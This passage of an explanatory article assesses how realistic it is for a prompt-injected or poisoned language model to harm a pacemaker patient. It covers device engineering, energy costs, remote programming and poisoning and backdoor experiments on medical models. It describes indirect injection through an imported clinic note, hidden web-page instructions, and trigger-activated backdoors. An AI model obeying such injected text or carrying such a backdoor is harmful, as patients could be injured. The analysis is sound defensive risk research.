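# Prompt injection and poisoned language models in medical devices: how realistic is the pacemaker scenario?

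## The pacemaker scenario and the conditions it needs

The pacemaker scenario is a hypothetical cyberattack on a patient with a heart implant. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, helps run the implant. An attacker corrupts the model's training text or inserts hostile text into its input during use, and the model's output then harms the patient.

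In one possible version of the scenario, a seventy-year-old woman has a pacemaker because her own heart beats too slowly to keep her conscious. Every night, a unit beside her bed sends the implant's data to the manufacturer's server, where a language model reads the data along with her clinic notes and adjusts the pacemaker's settings. One of the notes came from outside the hospital and contains a sentence that somebody wrote for the model, not for her doctors. The model treats the sentence as an instruction and produces a new setting, which the server sends to the implant. The next morning, the pacemaker gives no pulse at a moment when her heart needs one, and she faints on the stairs.

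The case describes no real patient, product or attack, but similar scenarios existed before AI was involved. In the television series *Homeland*, a fictional US vice president died through a hacked pacemaker, as Reason's *When Your Heart Becomes a Snitch* recalls. In 2013 the former vice president Dick Cheney revealed that his own implant's wireless functions had been disabled because he feared that somebody might stop his heart with a malicious signal. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) cites this as a sign of how seriously prominent patients take the risk. In both cases the attacker would send commands to the implant itself, whereas a language model would also allow attacks through text.

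### What a pacemaker senses and delivers

A pacemaker is a battery-powered device that keeps the heart from beating too slowly. It does the job of the sinoatrial node, the tissue that normally sets the heart's rhythm, or makes up for a failing electrical connection between the upper and lower chambers. A surgeon places the generator, a titanium case that often weighs less than 30 grams, under the skin below the collarbone and runs wires (leads) through a vein into the heart (Merck Manuals; 2 Minute Medicine).

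The leads carry the heart's electrical signals to the generator and carry a pulse back when the heart needs one. In its simplest mode, the device runs a timer. With a lower limit of 60 beats a minute, for example, the timer lasts one second. A natural beat resets it, and if no beat arrives in that time, the generator fires a pulse that makes the heart muscle contract. A doctor or technician sets that limit, the strength of the pulse and the sensitivity to natural beats with a programmer, the clinic equipment that reads an implant and changes its settings. Many patients also have a home monitor, which is a bedside unit or phone app that sends the implant's data to the manufacturer's server.

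A pacemaker can fail in several ways. *Management of radiation oncology patients with a pacemaker or ICD*, a Dutch guideline, lists loss of pacing, very rapid pacing and oversensing, in which the device mistakes other electrical activity for heartbeats and withholds its pulses. The guideline is about radiotherapy, but a malicious setting would have to cause harm through much the same failures. Tampering could also work more slowly. *Patient informed consent, ethical and legal considerations* describes how an attacker might drain the battery or block communications so that the clinic isn't alerted to an emergency. It counts mental harm and loss of privacy as well as physical harm.

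The harm from a pacemaker failure depends on the patient. Some people need only occasional pacing, while others are pacing-dependent, meaning their heart doesn't produce an adequate rhythm without the device. For dependent patients, a loss of pacing can cause fainting, serious injury or sudden death, and rescuers may have to resuscitate them and pace the heart externally. According to the Dutch guideline, around 10% of a mixed population is dependent, with a range of 2% to 63%. In *Prognosis of pacing-dependent patients with cardiovascular implantable electronic devices*, Grimm, Erdmann and colleagues (2024) counted 130 dependent patients among 786 with cardiac implants at their German hospital, or about 17%, defining dependence as the absence of a natural rhythm of at least 30 beats a minute.

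The range is probably wide partly because studies define dependency differently. *Pacemaker Dependency after Cardiac Surgery* compared eight studies, six of which lowered the pacing rate and looked for a natural rhythm. Three of them went down to 30 beats a minute and two only to 40, and they waited between 10 and 30 seconds for a rhythm to appear, so a patient could count as dependent in one study and not in another. Whatever the exact share, an attack that only switches pacing off threatens the lives of a minority of pacemaker patients, including the woman in the story. Very rapid pacing could endanger others too.

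### How developers train a language model, and how people use it

A large language model is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text, that produces output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These models have billions to trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, according to *Artificial Intelligence Large Language Models in Cardiology* (Chen, Liang and Ge, 2025).

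Training sets those numbers. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Nothing in the procedure checks whether the text is true. Developers then usually train the model further on smaller sets of examples, which is called fine-tuning. One common form, instruction tuning, uses requests paired with suitable answers, so that the model responds to a question instead of continuing it.

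Once the model is in use, its parameters normally stay fixed, and only the input changes. The input contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and, in many products, documents that other software retrieves for that question. Adding retrieved documents is called retrieval-augmented generation, which *Transformer models in cardiovascular medicine* classes as a way of deploying a model, not an ability of the model itself. A small example from cardiology is BeatBot, a chatbot that answers questions about cardiac implants, which Ganis, Pham and colleagues describe in *Best Poster Abstracts for the 17th Asia Pacific Heart Rhythm Society*. They loaded 370 publicly available manuals and programming tools from the manufacturers, split them into chunks and stored each chunk as a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question comes in, software of this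 kind finds the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's and adds those chunks to the model's input. The model receives the developer's instructions, the question and the manual excerpts as one string of tokens.

### Poisoning, backdoors and injection

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups threats to clinical language models by whether an attacker interferes while the model is being trained or while it is in use.

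Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, someone could publish many pages claiming that Canberra is on the coast and wait for a developer to collect them as training data. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model might answer every question normally until it receives a certain nonsense word, and then answer in rhyme. A tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to come across it. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by getting hold of the model's file and editing its parameters directly. Goh and colleagues call the second method model poisoning and consider it a risk for hospitals that build on freely available models.

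Prompt injection happens later, when a model follows text in its input as an instruction although it should have treated it as data. In direct injection, the user types the text. Willison, in *Prompt injection*, mentions a bot that people got to talk like a pirate, which did little harm. In indirect injection, the text arrives in a document, message or record that the model reads. Suppose a recipe page contains an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for any AI program to recommend extra cheese. A reader who requests a summary gets advice about cheese that neither the reader nor the developer asked for. In a hospital, the text could arrive in an imported clinical note, as Goh and colleagues point out. The sentence in the woman's file is an indirect injection.

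In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier compares the weakness to one in the old telephone network. In the 1960s, callers could make free calls by playing a 2,600-hertz tone, which a toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce, because AT&T's switches received commands on the same line that carried voices. The trick stopped working when the telephone system moved the commands to a separate channel. Schneier argued in 2024 that nobody knows how to separate commands from data in a language model, where any incoming text can affect what the model does next. He also counts malicious instructions in training data as prompt injection. Goh and colleagues distinguish poisoning from prompt injection, which is more useful for the pacemaker scenario because poisoning requires access to the training data, perhaps years before the harm, while injection requires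 access to one patient's records or messages.

An ordinary break-in does not need a language model. The attacker replaces the device's firmware (the stored software that controls its hardware) or sends the device forged commands. *Hacket pacemaker* (Jørgenrud, 2026) reports that students at the Norwegian university NTNU ran code of their own choosing on a pacemaker. An attack through a backdoored model doesn't require any foreign code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a model as one that has learned a conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose if the trigger appears. A device that checks whether its software is the genuine release would not detect a poisoned model that the developer had unknowingly released.

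Two other attacks loosely resemble the scenario. In false data injection, an attacker feeds a device wrong measurements, for example through a compromised sensor, so that a sound algorithm produces a harmful result. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* describes a case in which altered glucose readings led a machine-learning system to classify dangerously low blood sugar as high. In the second attack, an attacker tampers with the hardware a model runs on. Lyngaas (2026) reported on research of this kind in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. Neither attack works through text that a language model learns from or reads, so neither is evidence that poisoning or prompt injection would succeed.

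### Three versions of the scenario

A language model could have a part in running the implant in three ways. In the in-implant version, the model runs on the pacemaker's own chip and battery. In the remote-control version, which is the one in the story, the model runs on a server or phone and can change the pacemaker's settings. In the advisory version, it only summarises data, sorts alerts or recommends settings, and a person acts on its output. BeatBot is a real system similar to the advisory version, but it draws its answers from manufacturers' documents and does not manage any patient's implant.

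Willison's argument about the pirate bot shows why these differences matter. If a program shows its output only to the person who typed the text, a successful trick is mostly a curiosity. The same trick becomes dangerous once developers give the model tools that let its output trigger actions in other software. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not yet authorised any medical device based on generative AI, but the agency's discussion paper of August 2026 makes a similar distinction. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the paper places a device on two axes, one running from purely informational output to fully autonomous action and the other from limited to severe consequences if somebody relies on a wrong output. The FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation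 of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so the axes are a way of thinking about risk rather than a rule.

For a pacing-dependent patient, a wrong setting is severe in all three versions. The versions differ on the axis of action, and the advisory version spans a wide range of it. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), risk under the framework depends on how strongly a tool directs its user toward a particular step. A model that condenses a month of heart data into a paragraph leaves the decision with the cardiologist. A model that proposes an exact setting beside an approval button leaves the cardiologist less of the decision, and if the cardiologist approves every proposal unread, the advisory version is effectively the remote-control version.

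### Five conditions

All three versions need the same five things to be true together. Each calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Condition | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| A language model is in the system | Engineering arithmetic on memory, speed and battery power; the record of products in use |
| An attacker can reach its training data or its input | Security tests of real devices and their servers; knowledge of where training text and patient records come from |
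| The model then gives the output the attacker wants | Experiments that poison models or inject instructions into their input |
| That output changes treatment | The design of the implant and its remote links; the way clinicians use a model's advice; studies that measure harm to patients |
| Nothing independent stops it | Limits in the device, human review, and the rules that require them |

The conditions form a chain, and a little notation helps to show what a single experiment can contribute. Let *p*₁ be the probability that a language model is in the system, *p*₂ the probability that an attacker can reach it given that it is there, and so on, each conditional on those before it. The probability of harm is then

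*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

A laboratory experiment on a poisoned or injected model normally reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gave the output the attacker wanted. This rate estimates only *p*₃, because the experimenters supplied the model and gave themselves access. To use invented numbers, if the success rate were 90% and each of the other four terms were 0.1, *P* would be about 0.00009, or nine in 100,000. If a manufacturer built the remote-control version, *p*₁ would be 1 for its patients, and *P* would rise tenfold without any change in the attack. The terms are also correlated. For example, a developer who connects the model to more records makes it more useful and gives the attacker more places to put text.

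A model can follow a hostile instruction, which meets the third condition, without harming the patient, which is the fourth. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) cites results from the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark, a set of tests for medical language models, in which attack success and clinical harm could diverge substantially. The model may produce something that no clinician would act on, or that would make no difference to the patient if one did. In a pacemaker, the output would also have to become a setting that the device accepts.

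The word "independent" in the last condition excludes some defences, such as a second language model that screens the input of the first. As Schneier notes, the second model would need protection from prompt injection too. A fixed limit on what the device can do is independent when it is enforced by hardware or simple code that no model output can change. A clinician who checks the recommendation against the patient's own data is also independent, provided that the check takes place.

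Two kinds of event are not instances of the scenario, even if they harm the patient. The first is a language model giving dangerous advice by mistake, with no attacker involved, though such errors do bear on whether to use one near a pacemaker. The second is an attack by someone who can already send commands directly to the implant and so doesn't need the model. A test that finds this weakness is mixed evidence for the scenario. It shows that an outsider can reach the device, and perhaps that nothing stops a harmful setting, but the same weakness gives an attacker a reason to bypass the model.

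## Engineering limits: could a language model run in or control a pacemaker?

The scenario requires a language model somewhere in the pacemaker system. The battery is the main obstacle to running one inside the implant. A pacemaker runs for roughly a decade without recharging, and when the battery runs down, a surgeon has to replace the generator. Replacements already make up 30–40% of all procedures on cardiac implants, according to *Cardiac implantable electronic devices' longevity* (Defaye, Boveda and colleagues, 2025).

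### The energy in a pacemaker battery

Defaye and colleagues took battery capacities from the manufacturers' manuals and worked out the currents from the battery lives that the manuals promise. One of their examples, Medtronic's Azure XT DR, has a battery of 3.25 volts and 0.97 ampere-hours, counted up to the point at which the device signals that it needs replacing. An ampere-hour is the charge that a current of one ampere carries in 3,600 seconds, and energy is charge times voltage:

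*E* = 0.97 × 3,600 × 3.25 ≈ 11,300 joules

That is less than three food calories. The circuits draw about 7 microamperes (millionths of an ampere) continuously, and pacing every beat at 60 beats a minute adds about 2 more if the pulses are 2.5 volts. Nine microamperes at 3.25 volts is about 29 microwatts, so the battery lasts a little over 12 years. That power is within the range of 10 to 100 microwatts reported for pacemakers by Moerke, Wolff and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *New strategies for energy supply of cardiac implantable devices*, also gives about 15 microjoules for each pacing pulse.

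Defaye and colleagues estimate that readjusting the pulse strength at every beat draws about 1 microampere. In the example device, one extra microampere would shorten the battery's life by more than a year.

### What a token costs

The best recent energy measurements for small language models come from phones. In *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2026) recorded current and voltage on two Google phones running several models. One was Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about one billion parameters. On a Pixel 8 Pro, its answers to a set of ordinary questions averaged 380 tokens and took 156 joules and 24 seconds to write, or about 0.41 joules and 64 milliseconds per token. The measurement covers the whole phone, including a dimmed screen, so the model itself used somewhat less energy.

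*The Battery Price of edge AI* (Guégain and Coignion, 2026) supports the same conclusion with results for an iPhone 14. It reports 0.301 milligrams of carbon dioxide equivalent per token for a compressed version of the same model. Working backwards through the paper's emissions formula gives about 0.25 joules per token. Both energy figures are higher than a popular rule of thumb of 0.1 joules per token for every billion parameters, which *MobileLLM* (2024) takes from papers published in 2012 and 2016.

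Data-centre hardware can use less energy per token than phones. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) estimates 0.374 joules per output token for a model with 120 billion parameters and treats energy as proportional to model size, which implies about 0.003 joules for a model with one billion. That figure is calculated, not measured, and is probably too low for small models. Guégain and Coignion measured a much smaller advantage. A server processing a hundred prompts at once used, on average, about a third as much energy per token as the phones.

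The table shows all four values applied to the example battery. The last column is calculated as if the implant used all of its normal 29 microwatts for the language model and none for the heart.

| Basis for a one-billion-parameter model | Joules per token | Tokens in a full battery | Time per token on the normal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, Hu and colleagues | 0.41 | about 28,000 | 3.9 hours |
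| Phone, derived from Guégain and Coignion | 0.25 | about 45,000 | 2.4 hours |
| Rule of thumb in *MobileLLM* | 0.1 | about 113,000 | 57 minutes |
| Data-centre estimate, scaled from *From Tokens to Watt-hours* | 0.003 | about 3.6 million | just under 2 minutes |

At the energy per token measured on phones, a pacemaker battery holds enough energy to generate a long magazine article or two. A leadless pacemaker, a capsule small enough to sit inside the heart, holds far less. Generating about 3,400 tokens at 0.41 joules each would drain the 0.12 ampere-hour battery in Medtronic's Micra.

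These figures leave out the energy needed to process the question. In the same tests on the Pixel 8 Pro, the model needed another 125 joules and 35 seconds to process a 56-token question before it wrote anything. With that included, about forty questions and answers would drain the Azure's battery. The real number is probably higher, because the energy needed to process a question depends heavily on the software. Hu and colleagues attribute the slow start partly to phone software that doesn't process a question's tokens in parallel. In Guégain and Coignion's tests, which used a different program, the first token appeared within a second and a half on both phones.

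A pacemaker battery's internal resistance also limits how much power it can deliver. In the traditional lithium-iodine type, this resistance rises from 50–100 ohms when the battery is new to 20,000 ohms or more at the end, according to Moerke and colleagues. *Trends in Cardiac Pacemaker Batteries*, a 2004 review, gives 2.8 volts for the unloaded battery, a minimum of 2.2 volts for the control circuits and a resistance of 10,000 ohms at the end of the battery's life. The voltage can therefore drop by no more than 0.6 volts across the resistance, which limits the worn battery to 60 microamperes, or about 130 microwatts. A new battery with a resistance of 100 ohms could supply about 13 milliwatts. The Pixel 8 Pro drew 6.4 watts while Llama was generating text, nearly five hundred times what the new battery could supply.

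Other batteries can deliver more power. An implanted defibrillator charges a capacitor from its battery and can deliver a shock of up to 40 joules, enough energy for about a hundred tokens. A manufacturer could overcome the power limit with a similar design, but each token would still use the same energy from the battery.

### The smallest working models

A model with far fewer than a billion parameters might fit, since the smallest language models now run on microcontrollers, the single-chip computers inside household appliances and cars. In *te-comp*, Ngo (2026) put a model with 8.3 million parameters on a $25, 160-megahertz automotive chip. Ngo made it fit by storing the weights at about 4.5 bits each and cutting the vocabulary from about 50,000 tokens to 14,600. The software filled 3.62 of the chip's 4 megabytes of permanent memory and about half of its 512 kilobytes of working memory.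 The model generated one token every 1.15 seconds and could take into account only 96 tokens at a time.

The model learned from TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories, and Ngo demonstrated it in short conversations on the board. That training does not equip it to interpret a heart recording or choose a pacing rate. Its 96-token window would hold a few sentences of a clinic note.

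Some microcontrollers are faster because they include a neural accelerator, a circuit built for neural-network arithmetic. *STEdgeFormer* (2026) describes a story-writing model with 4.1 million parameters running on one. An early version took 1,450 milliseconds because the accelerator could not handle some of its operations. After the developers replaced those operations, the model took 40 milliseconds but predicted text slightly less well. It still needed 6.5 megabytes of working memory. *EmbBERT* (2025) describes a language model that fits into 2 megabytes, but models of its type mainly sort and label text and don't write it.

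One billion parameters at four bits each take up about 500 megabytes, 125 times the permanent memory of Ngo's chip. Memory is probably the easiest engineering limit to overcome, because storage chips keep getting denser. But a bigger memory chip would not solve the battery problem, because a language model has to read nearly all its parameters for every token, and Guégain and Coignion note that moving data in and out of memory accounts for much of the energy a phone uses.

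### Why a timer suits pacing better

At 60 beats a minute, a pacemaker has one second to decide whether to fire. Ngo's model would take longer than that to generate its first token. A model small enough to run on a phone could generate about fifteen tokens in a second once it had read its input, and a model on an accelerator might generate more. Speed alone therefore doesn't rule out a language model, but a pacemaker needs a guarantee that it will meet the deadline on every beat, not just on average.

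A language model would have very little to do in the pacing decision itself. In the simplest mode, the pacemaker either fires or waits, and a timer determines which through a comparison that takes the same tiny amount of time and energy at every beat. Engineers can list and test every state of the timer, which they can't do for a network with millions of parameters, particularly if the software picks each token partly at random, as language-model software commonly does. They would also have to convert the heart's electrical signal into tokens and the model's text back into a decision to fire or wait.

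How much more efficient would language models have to become? That depends on what the model is for. If it writes *r* tokens a second at *e* joules each, in a device that otherwise uses a power *P*, the battery lasts for

*L* = *E* / (*P* + *re*).

A model that wrote only one 100-token note a day, at 0.41 joules per token, would use sixteen times as much power as the rest of the pacemaker, not counting the energy needed to read the input. The battery would last less than nine months instead of 12 years. If the model generated one token per heartbeat, the battery would run out in under eight hours.

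If the manufacturer let the model add a tenth to the pacemaker's power consumption, the battery would last about a year less and the model would have a quarter of a joule a day. The daily note would fit within that allowance if each token took 2.5 millijoules, about 160 times less than on the Pixel 8 Pro and slightly less than the data-centre estimate. To write a token at every beat, the model could use only 2.9 microjoules per token, about 140,000 times less than on the phone. A much smaller model could close part of the gap. But to write 96 tokens a day within the same allowance, Ngo's chip would have to run on 2.3 milliwatts, which is far more than a worn lithium-iodine battery can deliver directly.

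Recharging the battery inside the body would change this calculation, and Moerke and colleagues review several ways of doing it. A generator driven by the heart's motion produced 2.6 microwatts in a pig, enough for one token every 44 hours if the model used as much energy per token as one running on a phone. In another pig experiment, a 3.24-square-centimetre solar module under the skin produced more than 3,500 microwatts per square centimetre. An hour at that output would power about a hundred tokens, although the output depended strongly on the module's depth.

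So an implant that writes one short note a day might be physically possible, at least as a future device. But there seems to be little reason to build one, because a pacemaker with a home monitor already sends its data to machines with plenty of power. In the notation of the previous section, *p*₁ is close to zero for a model inside the implant, and it is likely to stay there for a long time for a model that decides each beat.

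### How data and commands travel

Outside the implant, a language model would be limited by the available connections rather than by energy. The programmer can send data to the implant and receive data from it, but only during a session. Between visits, the home monitor sends data from the implant to the manufacturer's server, and clinic staff view it on the manufacturer's website or in a report. The home-monitoring systems in general use at the start of this decade did not let the clinic send new settings back by this route.

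| Link | Towards the clinic | Towards the implant | Person involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant and programmer | Recordings, measurements, current settings | New settings | Clinician or technician at the programmer |
| Implant, home monitor and server | Recordings and alerts | No new pacing settings in ordinary monitoring | None during the transfer |
| Server and clinic | Reports and alerts | Nothing | Staff who read them and decide what to do |
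| Distant computer and programmer | The programmer's screen | Commands that the programmer passes to the implant | Doctor at a distance, helper beside the patient |

Cardiac implants now routinely send data to remote servers. In the international guideline *HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement on practical management of the remote device clinic*, Ferrick, Raj and colleagues (2023) call remote monitoring the standard of care for patients with these implants. They estimate that there are about 1.7 million new implants a year worldwide and warn that the growing flow of data strains clinics already short of staff. They list remote programming under knowledge gaps and future needs.

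*Exploration of pacemaker-specific disease management based on a generalist-specialist collaboration model* (2026), a case report from Shanghai, shows that several people can be involved before an implant's data leads to a decision. In the service it describes, a community clinic requests a check, Medtronic's CareLink system transfers the data, an engineer writes an evaluation, a cardiologist approves it, and the clinic informs the patient. None of these steps sends a command to the implant.

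The patient in the report was an 88-year-old woman with chest tightness and swollen legs, whose pacemaker was pacing the lower right chamber of her heart 99.8% of the time. Her doctors concluded that the pacing had caused heart failure. They replaced the device with one that coordinates the chambers better and raised the lower rate limit from 60 to 70 beats a minute. To make these decisions, they had to combine the pacing record with her symptoms, blood tests, heart tracings and medical history. A timer cannot combine such information, and the need to do so is the most plausible reason for wanting a language model alongside a pacemaker.

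### Changing settings from a distance

Doctors can already reprogram a pacemaker without being in the room. Between 2020 and 2022, a cardiology practice in Florida tried this with 150 patients at home, 99 with pacemakers and 51 with implanted defibrillators. A technician brought a Medtronic programmer and a tablet to the patient's house and connected the programmer to a mobile hotspot. The doctor joined by video, generated a one-time key through an outside remote-access service and read it aloud, and the technician typed it in. The doctor then operated the programmer remotely, mostly from the local office but sometimes from as far away as Greece or Peru.

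Each patient had two sessions, which averaged 11 minutes. The doctors changed settings for medical reasons in 58 of the 300 sessions (19%). The practice reported this as 39%, which is right only if the denominator is the 150 patients. Common changes were to the pacing mode and the lower rate limit, the kind of settings an attacker would want to alter. In 26 sessions the connection failed at the start and the team had to restore it. There were no complications related to the study, but it had no control group and was supported by a grant from the programmer's manufacturer.

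The trial used technology that the FDA had already approved. Hospitals used it mainly for MRI scans. A company representative would log in to the programmer, switch the implant to a mode that is safe in the scanner, and restore the old settings afterwards. The approved uses excluded some tests, including a check of the heart's underlying rhythm. For patients at home, a doctor chose every setting, and a trained technician stood by but was not supposed to make medical decisions.

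In this arrangement the distant computer communicates with the implant only by sending commands through a programmer, which has to be near the patient. An attacker using the same path would need a programmer near the patient and an open session, or a weakness elsewhere in the system, such as those that security researchers look for in the devices and their firmware updates.

### Where a language model could sit

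The manufacturer's server is the most plausible place to run a language model. It has mains power and ample memory, and it already receives the implant's recordings. A model there could sort alerts, summarise months of data or combine the pacing record with clinic notes without any change to the implant. These tasks are all advisory, and the model could take a minute over each answer because none is needed within a heartbeat. The staff shortage that Ferrick and colleagues describe gives clinics a reason to want such a model.

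A phone that serves as a home monitor could also run a small model. The battery of the Pixel 8 that Guégain and Coignion tested holds about 64,000 joules. One question and answer would use less than half a percent of that, based on the energy use Hu and colleagues measured on the larger Pixel 8 Pro, and the owner can recharge the phone overnight. However, the phone would be limited to the answers a small model can give, and one of the 18 model versions that Guégain and Coignion tried could not complete its answers on the iPhone.

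For the remote-control version, a developer could put a model in the doctor's place in a session like the ones in Florida, where it would read the programmer's screen and choose the settings. This would need no new implant, but it would still need a programmer in the patient's home and somebody to start the session, so it could hardly happen every night while the patient slept.

The system in the opening story goes further, because its manufacturer would have to let the server send settings through the bedside unit to the implant without anyone approving them at either end. The energy and timing figures don't rule this out, since a new lower rate limit is a single number and it doesn't matter whether it arrives in a second or an hour. Whether such a product exists depends on what manufacturers build and regulators approve, so *p*₁ for this version could change within one product generation.

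Even then, the timer in the implant would still control pacing, using the last settings it had accepted. The language model could not take over, because pacing requires a decision every second and the connection sometimes drops.

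## Experiments that poison a model during training

A manufacturer that wanted a language model on its server would probably start with an existing one rather than train its own. It might adapt the model with medical examples, then connect it to the data coming from the implants. Another company would already have done most of the training, on text the manufacturer had never seen. An attacker could interfere at several stages of this process, each requiring a different kind of access.

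### Where an attacker could interfere

Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, relies heavily on the public web. This is the most open route for an attacker, who only needs a page that a developer's software will collect. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system that studies the problem, gives the example of false medical articles hidden in a page's code, where human visitors don't see them. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines The Pile, a public collection of training text. The paper's supplement sorts the collection's 22 parts by whether strangers could add false material to them. Seven were vulnerable, including a general crawl of the web and YouTube subtitles. Most of the medical material comes from PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, which the team counted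 as stable because people vet its contents.

Fine-tuning uses far less data, but an outsider can't poison that data simply by publishing samples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues point out that developers often get it from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied less thoroughly how practical this would be. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026), Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues list hospital staff who could add false samples during their ordinary work, such as radiology technicians and the people who maintain electronic records.

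An attacker could also poison a model privately and offer it to others. Researchers commonly share trained models because training is expensive, and clinical researchers often build on them, according to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*. Someone who gets hold of a model's file can also change its parameters directly, without training data.

| Point of attack | Access needed | Who might have it |
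|---|---|---|
| Web text for pre-training | A page that a developer's software collects | Anyone who can publish online |
| Fine-tuning data | A way to supply examples or ratings | Contractors, hospital staff |
| A model offered for download | A poisoned model that others decide to use | Anyone with the skill and computing power to fine-tune one |
| The stored parameters | The model's file, before the hospital or manufacturer installs it | An insider, or an intruder at the developer or the download site |

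### Medical misinformation in the training text

Alber and colleagues tested poisoning through web text by training small models on altered copies of The Pile. TechSpot reports that they chose 60 medical topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write false articles about some of these topics, and it produced 150,000 in a day. According to the study's supplement, 50,000 articles cost less than $100.

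The team trained one clean model and six poisoned ones, each with 1.3 billion parameters and 31.4 billion training tokens. In the poisoned models, 0.5% or 1% of the tokens came from the false articles. These models produced more harmful text about the attacked topics and, according to TechSpot, about other medical subjects too. The team then used false articles about vaccines to find the smallest amount of poisoned data that would work. Some of the models in these tests were larger, with 4 billion parameters and about 105 billion training tokens each.

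The lowest dose with a significant effect was 0.001% of the tokens. In *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, Tangermann quotes the paper's main result, that 2,000 false articles, which cost $5 to generate, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The quoted sentence doesn't say so, but this is almost certainly a rise in percentage points. Reviewers read hundreds of passages by hand, far too few to detect a relative increase of 4.8%, for example from 7% to 7.3%. The evidence for the effect is not overwhelming. Carew, a physician who summarised the study for other doctors, gives a *P* value of 0.038, so a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in 26 if the poisoning did nothing. He also notes that the team used only one training dataset.

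The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that relied on those scores would not have detected the poisoning. The benchmarks are exam-style tests with fixed answers, whereas the reviewers had judged passages that the models wrote after a short opening phrase. A model of this size also probably scores little above guessing on a medical licensing exam, so poisoning could not have lowered its score much.

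The team tried three ways to repair the poisoned models, and none significantly reduced the harm. On a 4-billion-parameter model with 0.001% poison, they tried adding an instruction to follow good medical evidence and, separately, supplying the most relevant of 23 million PubMed abstracts. They fine-tuned a different 4-billion-parameter model, with 0.1% poison, on about 16,000 medical questions and answers. But neither model had instruction tuning, which teaches models to follow requests and make good use of added documents. According to the supplement, the results might differ for models that had it. The abstract test also used only about 30 opening phrases, too few to rule out a moderate improvement.

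Checking the finished text worked better. GPT-4 breaks a passage into simple statements, each linking two medical terms by a relation, such as "aspirin may treat headache". Other software then looks up each statement in a knowledge graph, here a database of 416,302 accepted medical relations. If any statement is missing, the system flags the passage as possibly harmful. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful.

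Those figures are less impressive given the make-up of the test. Together with the overall accuracy of 78.1%, they imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If a hospital's model gave 1,000 answers, 70 of them harmful, the check would catch 64 of the 70 at the same rates but also flag about 525 good answers, and staff would soon learn to ignore it. The check also compares statements with general medical knowledge, so it cannot determine whether a setting is safe for a particular patient. For example, a lower rate limit of 40 beats a minute is acceptable for some patients and dangerous for others.

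NYU Langone reported that the study's researchers injected misinformation into GPT-4 and Llama 2, but according to the supplement, they poisoned only the small models they had trained themselves. Nobody outside OpenAI could have altered GPT-4's pre-training data in an experiment of this kind, so the result for commercial models is extrapolated from the small ones.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

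The false vaccine articles contained no trigger, so the damage could appear in an answer to anyone. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute among others, studied backdoors instead. They tested whether an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage, which would make large models harder to poison because they learn from more text.

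The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used roughly 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the larger models received more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared in its input, and then produce gibberish.

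To measure the gibberish, they used perplexity, which is low when text is predictable and high when it isn't. For a text of *N* tokens, to which a model assigns the probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ log *q*ᵢ ).

A perplexity of 50 means that the model's prediction of each token is as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. It rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

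A worked example shows why this matters. If poisoned text makes up a fraction *f* of a training set of *T* tokens, and each poisoned document has *d* tokens, the number of documents is

*n* = *f* × *T* / *d*.

Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest. Poisoning the largest model took no more documents than poisoning the smallest, whereas it would have taken about 5,400 if the attack required a fixed percentage of the training data.

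The same formula gives a very different result for medical misinformation. According to TechSpot, Alber and colleagues estimated that an attack on the version of Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. At 500 tokens each, those articles total 20 million tokens, which matches their dose of 0.001%. The estimate assumes that the required percentage stays the same as the training set grows, an assumption that failed for the gibberish backdoor.

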